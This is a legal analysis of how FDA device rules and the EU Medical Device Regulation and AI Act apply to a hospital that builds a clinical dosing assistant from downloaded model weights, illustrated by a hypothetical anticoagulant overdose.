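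A hospital could meet the third criterion by designing its software to give a list of options, ranked or unranked, or to give prescription drug advice that follows the drug's current FDA-approved label. Labels for many anticoagulants list lower doses for patients with poor kidney function, and a tool built to find and display that passage would have shown the doctor the right information. The hospital's assistant had no safeguard to keep the model's advice consistent with the label.

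Enforcement discretion also gives less protection than the exemption. The function is still legally a device, and the FDA can change its policy. Because the FDA has not reviewed the product, its maker lacks the approval that some manufacturers use to block patients' lawsuits.

### Whether the doctor can review the basis

A function must also meet the fourth criterion to benefit from enforcement discretion. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which it says gets worse under time pressure. It therefore considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the suggestion. An assistant that doctors use to choose a long-term anticoagulant for an irregular heartbeat might pass, but one intended for a patient with a dangerous clot in the lungs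 probably would not. A general assistant may receive both kinds of question, so the hospital would have to define which decisions it is for and preferably block the others.

In the anticoagulant case, the assistant gave a dose without a caveat. If that was all it gave, the doctor had no basis to review, and the function fails this test. An assistant that gives reasons is a harder case, because a language model generates its reasons the same way it generates its answer, and nothing guarantees that they describe the calculation that produced the dose. It might write that it had considered the patient's kidney function when that information had no effect on the dose.

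How much this matters depends on what "basis" means. It could mean the medical grounds for the recommendation. If the assistant displays the kidney result and the relevant passage of the drug label, the doctor can check the dose against them without knowing how the model arrived at it. The statute gives this reading some support, because it aims to keep clinicians from relying primarily on the software. A doctor who works through the label and reaches the same dose has not relied primarily on the software.

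The FDA wants the clinician to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, even if the software is complex or proprietary. In one example, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails this test, partly because the clinician cannot tell which variables most influenced the recommendation and partly because details of the data used to develop and validate the tool are missing. A tool that ranks depression treatments fails because it does not provide the full reports of the studies it relies on, or identify those that best match the patient. A hospital that downloads a general-purpose model usually cannot describe the developer's training data in that detail, and cannot say reliably which facts in the record determined an answer.

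The guidance allows other approaches that achieve the same result, but says developers may need to test with users whether theirs does. Such a test would be worth doing because, although sources give doctors something to check, the experiment by Chanda and colleagues suggests they can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

The dosing function in the anticoagulant case therefore probably counts as a device. It gave one specific dose when other options may have been appropriate, and it gave the doctor little or nothing to review. An assistant that answered only non-urgent questions, displayed the patient's results beside the drug label and listed the options would have a good claim to the exemption, even if it used the same model.

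### The hospital as manufacturer

If the function is a device, someone should be responsible for it as its manufacturer. FDA regulations define "manufacturer" to include anyone who makes, assembles or processes a device. The hospital fine-tuned the weights, added the software that searches the record and decided what the tool was for, so it fits the definition better than either company. The January guidance does not mention tools that hospitals build for themselves.

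The hospital's best argument comes from the Act's exemption for licensed practitioners, who do not have to register with the FDA if they make devices solely for use in their own practice. This also frees them from the 510(k) requirement, which applies only to those who have to register. Under the FDA's policy on mobile medical apps, which the January guidance cites as still in force, the FDA does not consider a doctor a manufacturer for building an app and letting colleagues in a group practice use it. It would if the doctor promoted the app to other physicians generally.

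A hospital is not obviously a licensed practitioner, and the policy does not specify whether a hospital with thousands of staff resembles a group practice. The doctor who asked about the anticoagulant had no part in building the assistant. The hospital could also argue that the 510(k) requirement covers devices for commercial distribution and that it is not selling anything. Both arguments would be much weaker if the hospital supplied the model to other hospitals.

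Laboratory tests that hospitals develop and use in-house are the closest precedent. The FDA long maintained that these tests were devices but generally did not enforce the device requirements. In 2024 it issued a rule to start enforcing them. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*, holding that the tests were professional services and not devices. A hospital might argue that an assistant used only by its own doctors is also a professional service. The comparison is imperfect because the court relied partly on the idea that devices are physical products. But Congress plainly thought that some software could be a device, since it exempted particular software functions.

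The Act also stops the FDA from interfering with a practitioner's decision to use a legally marketed device for any condition. This protects medical judgement, including the doctor's decision to accept or reject a dose the assistant suggests. It helps the hospital less, because a device that needed FDA clearance and never received it is not legally marketed.

FDA advisers have disagreed about where the agency's authority ends. RAPS, an association for regulatory specialists, reported that members of an FDA panel debated in 2024 whether manufacturers or the health systems that deploy generative AI should be accountable for it. Some doubted that the FDA should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Peter Elkin, who chairs biomedical informatics at the University at Buffalo, thought local governance was probably more important than national governance.

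The hospital can reasonably argue that it did not have to register or seek clearance. Its argument that the dosing function is not a device is weaker. Saint-Luc could notify the Belgian authorities that its assistant was a device made in-house, but US law has no equivalent general category. A US hospital that wants certainty has to ask the FDA about its tool.

### The 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is not guidance and changes no policy. It leaves open which generative AI tools are devices and whether the FDA already has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's analysis, calls the question of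 which tools are devices a threshold issue for many developers. The FDA had already acknowledged open questions about its approach in a November 2024 briefing for its advisers.

For tools that are devices, the paper suggests assessing risk on a grid with two axes. One axis has four levels of activity:

- giving information without directing action
- giving information that directs action
- taking action under a clinician's supervision
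- acting autonomously

The other axis measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics reports that the paper places advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy near the low end and advice on adjusting a long-acting insulin dose near the high end, although both only provide information.

The anticoagulant answer resembles the insulin example. It directed the doctor to a particular dose, and an error could cause a serious bleed. If the assistant had also entered the prescription for the doctor to approve, it would have moved up a level on the activity axis. Careful wording would not lower its level, because the FDA regards an output as more directive when it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" or includes a disclaimer telling the user to consult a doctor.

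According to Lenz, the grid resembles the usual method of assessing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. It does not yet determine what a manufacturer has to do. Covington notes that the paper neither links positions on the grid to Classes I to III nor specifies how much evidence each position would require. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis idea but objects that it lacks objective criteria for placing a product. It argues that the FDA should first decide whether a function is a device, and not let the grid become a new classification system. The Chamber also fears that a small difference in how a manufacturer describes a product could greatly change the requirements. The Chamber represents model developers and device manufacturers, who have an interest in lighter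 rules, but its point about criteria also applies to hospitals, because two hospitals with the same assistant could reasonably place it differently.

### Testing the finished device

Under the paper's approach, the manufacturer would test the final product as users will receive it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others adapt for particular tasks. In the anticoagulant case, the final product is the hospital's version, so the technology company's published scores would not be enough.

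The FDA compares the process to the training and licensing of doctors. The manufacturer would first run the product through a large set of test cases, with the scoring method and pass marks fixed in advance. One proposed test area includes adjusting doses for weight and kidney function, which the model failed to do correctly in the anticoagulant case. Another checks whether answers stay the same when someone repeats or rephrases a question. The experts who judge the answers should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer, so a hospital could not rely only on its own pharmacists.

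The manufacturer would then confirm the results in realistic conditions. It might test the tool on past patient records, or run it during normal care and record its answers without showing them to clinicians. Hospitals are well placed to do both, since they already have the records and the clinicians. Higher-risk products might need a prospective clinical study, but the FDA does not propose one for every device. Lenz considers the methods reasonable but criticises the paper for not explaining how manufacturers should set the design requirements that determine the pass marks.

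The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The manufacturer might repeat the original tests periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real answers, and watch for declining performance. Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers, and says the FDA's device centre has been reluctant to make this kind of trade.

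### What a downloader gets from a master file

A company that builds a device on someone else's model may not know how the developer trained or tested it. The discussion paper therefore suggests that developers could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential master file on a model. Hall Render lists possible contents, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for different patient groups, and commitments about updates. A lawyer quoted by Morrison Foerster (2026) compares this with a practice for drugs that lets the maker of a gel capsule disclose its ingredients to the FDA while keeping them secret from other companies.

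A hospital that has only downloaded the weights would get nothing directly from such a file. The FDA would keep the file confidential, and a hospital that never applies to the FDA has no application in which to refer to it. A device manufacturer could refer to the file in its own application, but only with the developer's permission. Even then, the FDA's reviewers would read the file, but the manufacturer might never see it.

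The hospital could ask the developer for permission, but the developer earns nothing from the download and may not want to be associated with a medical use. According to Innolitics, the paper acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The file would also describe the model as it was before the small firm and the hospital changed it. It would not authorise the model for medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective. A developer that wanted to help hospitals could do more by publishing the same information with the weights.

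### Responses since October 2026

The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 submissions, with widely differing advice. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best able to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That argument is strong when a hospital buys a finished product but much weaker in the anticoagulant case, where the hospital made the last changes.

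*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 3 November that the FDA plans to develop a policy. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance followed only years later. In the meantime, as early as 2020, it began approving manufacturers' plans for future changes to AI devices case by case. Its decisions on individual generative AI products may again show what it expects before it issues guidance, but there will be no such decision for a hospital that keeps its tool in-house and never applies.

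## Who carries the duties under EU device and AI law?

In the EU, as in the US, most of the regulatory duties in the anticoagulant case fall on the hospital. Unlike US law, EU law has an express rule for hospitals that make devices for their own patients. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) lets them do so without outside approval if they meet certain conditions. A device that meets those conditions also appears to fall outside the strictest part of the EU's AI Act.

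### When software is a medical device

Under the MDR, which has applied since May 2021, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. General-purpose software does not become a device just because a hospital uses it. As in the US, each function needs its own analysis, and recommending a dose for a particular patient is almost certainly a device function. The Court of Justice of the European Union came close to deciding this in a 2017 case brought by the French trade body Snitem, when it held that prescribing software is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The case concerned the directive that preceded the MDR, but the two definitions are similar.

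The MDR has no equivalent of the US exemption for recommendations whose basis a doctor can review. A hospital could make its product safer by displaying the kidney result and the drug label beside the dose, but the product would still be a device.

Rule 11 of the MDR sets the risk class of software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software is in Class I. An anticoagulant overdose can kill, so the rule's wording points to Class III. A manufacturer might argue for IIb because most dosing errors do less harm, but IIa would be hard to defend.

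For devices in Class IIa or higher, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities designate to assess devices. The manufacturer must also evaluate the device clinically, monitor it in use and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the manufacturer gives the device away, as long as it does so in the course of a commercial activity.

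### Devices a hospital makes for itself

Article 5(5) of the MDR frees a hospital from most of this if it makes a device and uses it only within the institution. The device must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements in the MDR's first annex, and the hospital must satisfy every one of these conditions:

- It does not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
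- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
- It records why no equivalent device on the market meets the specific needs of its patients, or meets them well enough.
- It documents the device's purpose, design, manufacture and performance, and follows that documentation.
- It publishes a declaration that the device meets the safety requirements, with reasons for any it does not fully meet.
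- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects faults.
- It explains to the national authority, on request, why it made, modified and used the device.

Member states can inspect hospitals, ask for more information and restrict particular types of device. Saint-Luc in Brussels used this route for its assistant.

Starting from downloaded weights probably does not rule out the exemption. The hospital in the anticoagulant case trained the model further, connected it to the record and gave it a medical purpose, steps that together look like making a device.

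The condition about equivalent devices is likely to cause more trouble. Hospitals mostly cite privacy and cost as their reasons for using local models, but the MDR requires a justification based on patients' needs. Saint-Luc's wish to customise and validate its model is closer to such a justification. A hospital might also argue that no certified assistant works well in its patients' language. Both arguments weaken as certified products improve, so a justification written in 2026 may no longer hold in 2028.

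Under the ban on transfers, a hospital loses the exemption if it gives its fine-tuned assistant to another hospital that is a separate legal entity, even one in the same group. An EU hospital that shared ownership of its model with a company, as Severance does in Seoul, would have to show that it had not transferred the device.

A hospital that uses the exemption still has to test the device. If the hospital in the anticoagulant case never checked whether doses changed with kidney function, it had little basis for declaring the device safe. It also could not rely on doctors' ratings alone to review clinical experience.

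A hospital that fails even one condition loses the whole exemption and becomes an ordinary manufacturer using a Class IIb or III device without a certificate.

### When a medical device is high-risk under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. A medical device that is itself an AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if device law requires a third party, called a notified body, to assess it. The AI Act therefore uses the MDR's classification and does not change it. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI medical devices are high-risk because they need this assessment.

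In 2026 EU legislators narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude features that only assist users or improve efficiency. This does not exempt a dosing assistant, because the assistant is the whole device, not a component, and its failure would endanger health in any case.

The AI Act divides the duties for a high-risk system between the provider, which markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and have the system assessed before use. It must then monitor the system and report serious incidents. Articles 13 to 15 add requirements on accuracy and on what the provider must tell users.

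The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and report serious incidents. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. If chat histories were part of the logs of a high-risk system, the hospital would have to justify a retention limit as short as Bonn's 30 days.

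One organisation can be both provider and deployer. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a hospital can be a provider without supplying the system to anyone else.

### Whether an in-house device is high-risk

The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states, and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board answered this question in joint guidance in June 2025 (MDCG 2025-6). MDCG (2025) reasons that high-risk status depends on assessment by a notified body, and that a device meeting the conditions of Article 5(5) does not need that assessment and so is not high-risk. Other parts of the AI Act still apply to the device, including the list of prohibited practices.

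The guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the matter. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also provides an argument for the opposite view. Under the draft, a manufacturer cannot change a system's classification by choosing an easier assessment procedure. The classification depends on whether the law subjects the product to enhanced scrutiny before use. A critic could say that a dosing tool is the kind of product that needs such scrutiny, and that a hospital avoids it by choosing to build its own.

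MDCG's reading is still better. The Commission was writing about manufacturers who choose between procedures for the same product, and its draft does not mention in-house devices. Article 5(5) removes the requirement for an outside assessment altogether, and Article 6(1) of the AI Act applies only where that requirement exists.

A hospital that buys a certified assistant becomes the deployer of a high-risk system under the AI Act and must oversee it and keep logs. Oddly, it has none of those duties if it builds a similar assistant from downloaded weights with no outside check. MDCG evidently saw the problem and promised further guidance on "appropriate requirements for in-house" devices because of their inherent risks. The 2025 guidance explains how these assistants are classified but not what safeguards should replace the high-risk rules.

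A hospital could also lose the benefit under Annex III of the AI Act, which lists uses that are high-risk in themselves, including triage of emergency patients. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that this route operates alongside the one for medical devices. An in-house triage tool would therefore probably be high-risk even if no notified body were involved, although the hospital could assess it internally.

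Under the Commission's draft, a system presented as broadly useful, without consistent limits on its use, counts as intended for any high-risk use that is feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the material promotes them. If the hospital offered a general assistant to emergency doctors for any clinical question, a regulator could treat triage as one of its purposes. The hospital would do better to exclude triage in its instructions and training, and preferably to block triage questions in the software.

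### When a hospital becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer becomes the provider of someone else's system if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that stays high-risk, or gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it so. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed.

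| What the hospital does | Its position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Uses a certified assistant as supplied | Deployer |
| Puts its own name on that assistant | Provider, though a contract can allocate the duties differently |
| Fine-tunes that assistant on its own records | Provider, if the change is a substantial modification |
| Offers a general-purpose chatbot to its doctors for dosing | Provider, if the new purpose makes the system high-risk |
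| Downloads weights and builds an assistant around them | Provider under the ordinary definition |

The supplier of a certified assistant can plan for local fine-tuning. For systems that continue to learn after release, MDCG explains that changes are not substantial modifications if the manufacturer specified them in advance and the notified body checked them. Without such a plan, a substantially modified high-risk system needs a new assessment, even if only the current deployer continues to use it. Similarly, under the MDR, anyone who changes the purpose of a marketed device, or modifies the device in a way that may affect its compliance, takes on the manufacturer's duties.

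The last row of the table describes the anticoagulant case. Under the AI Act, a model is only a component, and it becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. If the small firm published only weights, the hospital built a system and put it into service rather than modifying an existing one, so it is the provider even without Article 25. Bonn's compliance department reached a different conclusion about its own hospital, which had also built an interface around downloaded weights, but a regulator might disagree with the department. Being the provider has few consequences as long as the system is not high-risk.

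It would have more if the hospital fell outside the in-house exemption, because a provider of a high-risk system needs information from its suppliers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, strengthened this part of the law. When a new provider takes over a system under Article 25, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore avoid having to give the hospital any of this help by including such a statement when it releases the system.

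Article 25 requires suppliers of components to have a written agreement with the provider of the high-risk system. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Read literally, this rule would require the technology company to have a written agreement with every hospital that used its weights in a high-risk system, including hospitals it didn't know about. The amended Act does not explain how that would work for a public download, and a standard licence that supplies the model "as is" does not contain the required information. The Omnibus also made breaches of these duties punishable by fines. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification.

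### General-purpose models and the open-source exemption

The technology company has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 53 of the AI Act requires such a provider to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations
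- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission took the view that a licence does not qualify if, for example, it bars commercial use or requires very large companies to obtain separate permission. Meta's Llama licences require such permission, so Llama probably does not qualify, although hospitals can download it freely.

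The exemption also does not cover models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whatever the licence.

The exemption does not cover finished systems either. An open-source licence can exclude an ordinary AI system from most of the AI Act, but not a high-risk one.

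The exemption removes the duty that is most useful to hospitals of the four. A hospital that builds on a closed model can expect documentation of the model's limitations, whereas one that builds on a qualifying open model has to rely on whatever the developer publishes. The justification is that anyone can inspect and test open weights. Testing reveals a good deal, but a hospital cannot learn from it which failures the developer already knew about.

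### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model counts as the provider of the modified version if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing operations that went into the original model. If the fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will use them to guide enforcement, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

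A common estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose the original model has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, roughly as Meta did with Llama 3. Training took about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold for systemic risk. A third of that training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

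Suppose the hospital fine-tunes the model on 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times. That is 300 million tokens, or about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. The small firm might train on much more text. If it used 90 gigabytes of medical text, as the Severance team did, it would process about 22 billion tokens, assuming four bytes per token.

| | Operations | Share of the one-third threshold | Share of the fixed threshold |
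|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, 300 million tokens | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.006% | 0.4% |
| Small firm, 22 billion tokens | 9 × 10²¹ | 0.4% | 28% |

Neither comes near the one-third threshold. The number of parameters is the same before and after, so the comparison depends on the amount of text. The hospital would have to process 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, but an archive of ten million documents of this length contains only 10 billion tokens. The firm could cross the fixed threshold by processing its text four times, but that threshold applies only if the firm cannot estimate the original compute.

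CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that if a fine-tuner changes a model enough to take on duties of its own, those duties cover only the modification. For example, the fine-tuner would add details of the new training data to the original documentation.

The threshold exempts thousands of small fine-tuners from paperwork, but computing power is a poor guide to medical risk. A short training run can make a model more overconfident or change how it answers dosing questions. These rules don't require a small firm below the threshold to tell the hospital about either change.

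### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as emergency triage |
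| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI medical devices that need outside assessment |

Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. High-risk systems in use before the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A hospital that keeps fine-tuning its assistant could lose this exemption with an update. Older systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The amended text applies this deadline only to systems already in use, although the law firm Cooley describes it as an extension for public-sector systems generally.

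Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whether or not the system is high-risk. Since the Omnibus, they do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. A hospital could meet this duty partly by teaching doctors that the assistant can sound certain when it is wrong.

Device manufacturers wanted more than a delay and lobbied for AI rules to apply to them only through device law. The European Parliament proposed this for all the product laws concerned, but Cuatrecasas' *EU Official Journal publishes Digital Omnibus on AI, amending AI Act* (2026) reports that the final text adopted it only for machinery. Medical devices remain directly subject to the high-risk rules. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers do not have to meet the same requirement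 twice.

Manufacturers may still get what they want from a separate proposal to revise the MDR, which the Commission published in December 2025 as COM(2025) 1023. It would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. It would also change how software is classified, which could affect which devices need a notified body. In mid-2026 it was still a proposal, and Taylor Wessing expected the debate over double regulation to continue as part of the MDR revision. Until legislators adopt it, manufacturers have to plan for August 2028.

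### The parties in the anticoagulant case

If the bleed happened in December 2026, the MDR would apply in full, but the AI Act's high-risk duties would not yet apply.

The technology company made no medical claims, so it is probably not a device manufacturer. It has the duties of a general-purpose model provider if it makes the model available in the EU, even if it is based elsewhere. If its licence qualifies as open source and the model has no systemic risk, it only has to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, neither of which would have warned the hospital about dosing errors.

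The small firm's position depends on how it described and packaged its model. If it offered working software for treatment decisions as part of its business, even for free, it was a device manufacturer and needed a certificate. The in-house exemption covers only health institutions. If the firm published bare weights for research, it probably did not supply a device. Cases in between, such as bare weights advertised for clinical use, are uncertain, because EU guidance describes software as a set of instructions that processes data, and a file of weights fits that description poorly. The firm is not a general-purpose model provider unless its training was far larger than usual.

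The hospital is the manufacturer of the dosing function under the MDR and the provider of the system under the AI Act. If it met every condition of Article 5(5), it needed no certificate, and its assistant would stay outside the high-risk rules for medical devices after August 2028. If it did not, it was in breach of the MDR on the day of the bleed, and after August 2028 it could also face the duties of a high-risk provider. It would then have only its own test results and whatever the two companies had published to help it comply.

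The doctor has no separate duties under either law for using the assistant at work. MDCG distinguishes the "user" in device law, who may be an individual health professional, from the "deployer" in the AI Act, which here is the hospital.

The in-house exemption also affects who must report the injury. An ordinary manufacturer would have to report the bleed to the authorities as a serious incident. A hospital that qualifies under Article 5(5) must review what happened and correct the fault. The MDR does not require it to report the bleed, but national law may.

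## What must be disclosed about the model's uncertainty?

Disclosure can cover a model's general performance or the reliability of a single answer. In the anticoagulant case, the hospital could have blocked dosing questions if it had known that the model tended to ignore kidney results, and the doctor could have checked the answer if warned that it was doubtful. US and EU rules mostly deal with general performance, and none expressly requires a confidence level for each answer. The duties fall mainly on whoever makes the finished product, so a hospital that builds an assistant from downloaded weights may have to produce this information itself.

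### General performance and doubt about one answer

Suppose the hospital tests its assistant on 200 dosing questions and finds 12 wrong answers, an error rate of 6%. Forty of the questions concern patients with poor kidney function, and nine of the errors are on those questions. The error rate is 22.5% for these patients and 1.9% for everyone else. A doctor who knows only the overall figure will trust the assistant too much with the patients it is most likely to harm. Forty questions is also a small sample, so the true rate for this group could plausibly be from about 12% to 38%. A useful disclosure of general performance would include the error rate for this group and the number of questions used to estimate it.

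Uncertainty about an answer can come from the patient's data or from the model. The record may lack a recent weight or contain an old kidney result, which ordinary software can detect and report. The model's uncertainty is harder to detect, and the hospital has to estimate it from token probabilities or from disagreement between repeated answers. A fixed line under every answer warning that AI can make mistakes discloses neither, because it gives no error rate and is the same for good and bad answers.

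### What the FDA expects of exempt decision support

Software can qualify for the US exemption for clinical decision support only if a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. For software to meet this fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends including results from clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge how well the software is likely to work for their patients, and identifying groups for which performance is untested or highly variable. For a model that advises on anticoagulants, those groups would include patients with poor kidney function if nobody had tested the model on them.

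For each patient, the output should also show relevant "knowns/unknowns". The FDA's examples of unknowns are missing, corrupted or unexpected input data. One of its example products lists treatments for kidney failure and shows whether expected information was missing from the record. Another suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease based on how far they walk, and flags missing daily step counts or large changes from day to day.

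These examples concern the patient's data, not the model's confidence. The FDA's broader purpose is to let clinicians assess the strengths and limitations of a recommendation. A developer could reasonably include a confidence estimate for that purpose, but the guidance does not expressly require one. In the anticoagulant case, the kidney results were in the record, so a check for missing data would have found nothing wrong. Listing the inputs beside the answer might have helped more, because the doctor would have seen a poor kidney result next to a full dose.

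The FDA also warns against information overload and wants the most relevant information to come first, so a hospital would do better to show one specific warning than a page of general limitations.

The statute sets the criterion, and the detailed recommendations are not binding. A developer that discloses nothing does not break a disclosure rule, but its software may lose the exemption and count as a device. Federal device law then requires labelling with adequate directions and warnings, but it does not specifically require a confidence level either. It is unclear how that law applies to a tool that a hospital builds for its own doctors.

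### Risk scores and model confidence

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software that gave a probability or risk score for a specific disease as a device. The FDA considered such a score a specific diagnostic output, so the software failed the third criterion. This covered many calculators that doctors used routinely.

The FDA dropped that general rule in January 2026. It now treats some long-term risk scores as single recommendations that qualify for enforcement discretion. The policy still excludes scores for urgent decisions and scores that rely on genetic data with no established relevance to the prediction.

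A patient's risk score is different from a model's confidence in its answer. If a well-calibrated tool gives 100 patients a 4% risk of bleeding, about four of them will bleed. If a well-calibrated model makes 100 dose recommendations with 96% confidence, about four will be wrong. The 4% risk estimate could itself be highly certain or little more than a guess. Displaying a 4% bleeding risk would not tell the doctor how likely the recommended dose is to be wrong.

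In diagnosis, a model's confidence can be the same number as the patient's probability of disease. For example, 85% confidence that a patient has pneumonia is in effect an 85% probability that the patient has it. Under the 2022 guidance, displaying this figure could have turned an exempt tool into a device, which gave developers a reason to hide the model's uncertainty. The 2026 change largely removes that reason for decisions that are not urgent.

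One new example in the guidance depends on good calibration. The FDA says a tool may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, and several diagnoses otherwise. An overconfident model would too often give only one. The FDA does not ask the developer of such a tool to measure its calibration, but without that measurement the developer could hardly show that the tool lists alternatives when it should.

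### The draft guidance on AI devices

If the dosing function is a device and its manufacturer applies to the FDA, the agency's expectations are more detailed. According to RAPS, FDA advisers recommended in November 2024 that applications for generative AI devices include estimates of uncertainty for the data and the model. Two months later, the agency published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance on all devices that use AI.

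The draft covers what manufacturers should tell the FDA, and what they should tell users through the interface and labelling. It includes an example model card, which briefly summarises what a model is for, how its developer built it and how well it works. Another example puts the card in the summary that accompanies a 510(k) clearance. The FDA publishes these summaries, so a hospital could compare products before buying.

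Most of this information concerns general performance. The law firm Fenwick's commentary, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, lists the measures the FDA mentions, including AUROC, counts of true and false positives, and results for different patient groups. These suit software that answers yes or no. The manufacturer of a dosing assistant would first have to define what counts as an error, such as any dose outside the drug's label.

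The FDA also refers to repeatability and reproducibility studies as a way to quantify the uncertainty of a device's output. In such a study, testers might ask the assistant the same dosing question 20 times and report how often the dose changed. This would measure how much the device's answers vary in general, but it would not warn a doctor about a particular answer or reveal a wrong dose that the model repeats every time.

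The guidance still appears to be a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its B-list, for documents the agency would publish as resources allowed. That fiscal year ended on 30 September. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, told MedTech Dive that the agency was reviewing comments to issue a final version. Even a final version would not be binding, and it would have little effect on a hospital that never applies for clearance.

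### The FDA's proposed calibration test

The August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI comes closer to addressing confidently wrong answers. One of its ten proposed testing areas, S.3, covers calibration, uncertainty and deferring to a clinician. Innolitics reports that the FDA would count false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure.

A manufacturer might test how the model handles uncertainty by comparing its responses to three groups of questions. In the first, the answer is settled and the model should give it. In the second, guidelines disagree or have changed since the model was trained, and the model should flag this. In the third, an essential fact is missing, and the model should prompt the user for it or refer the question to a clinician.

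A model that hedged every answer would not pass, because the FDA would also count excessive refusal as a failure under a separate test of whether a device stays within its intended scope. The manufacturer would have to balance withholding unreliable answers against refusing too often. That may be difficult with a weak model like Mariya's, which had to withhold most of its answers to become reliable.

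The test might not have caught the fault in the anticoagulant case, because reducing the dose of many anticoagulants for patients with poor kidney function is neither contested nor new. The error fits better under the paper's separate test of dose calculations. A manufacturer that ran both tests could combine them by checking how confident the model was on the dosing questions it got wrong.

The proposal concerns doubt about individual answers, but the manufacturer would report the results to the FDA as evidence of general performance. A device could pass by expressing doubt in words, without displaying a percentage.

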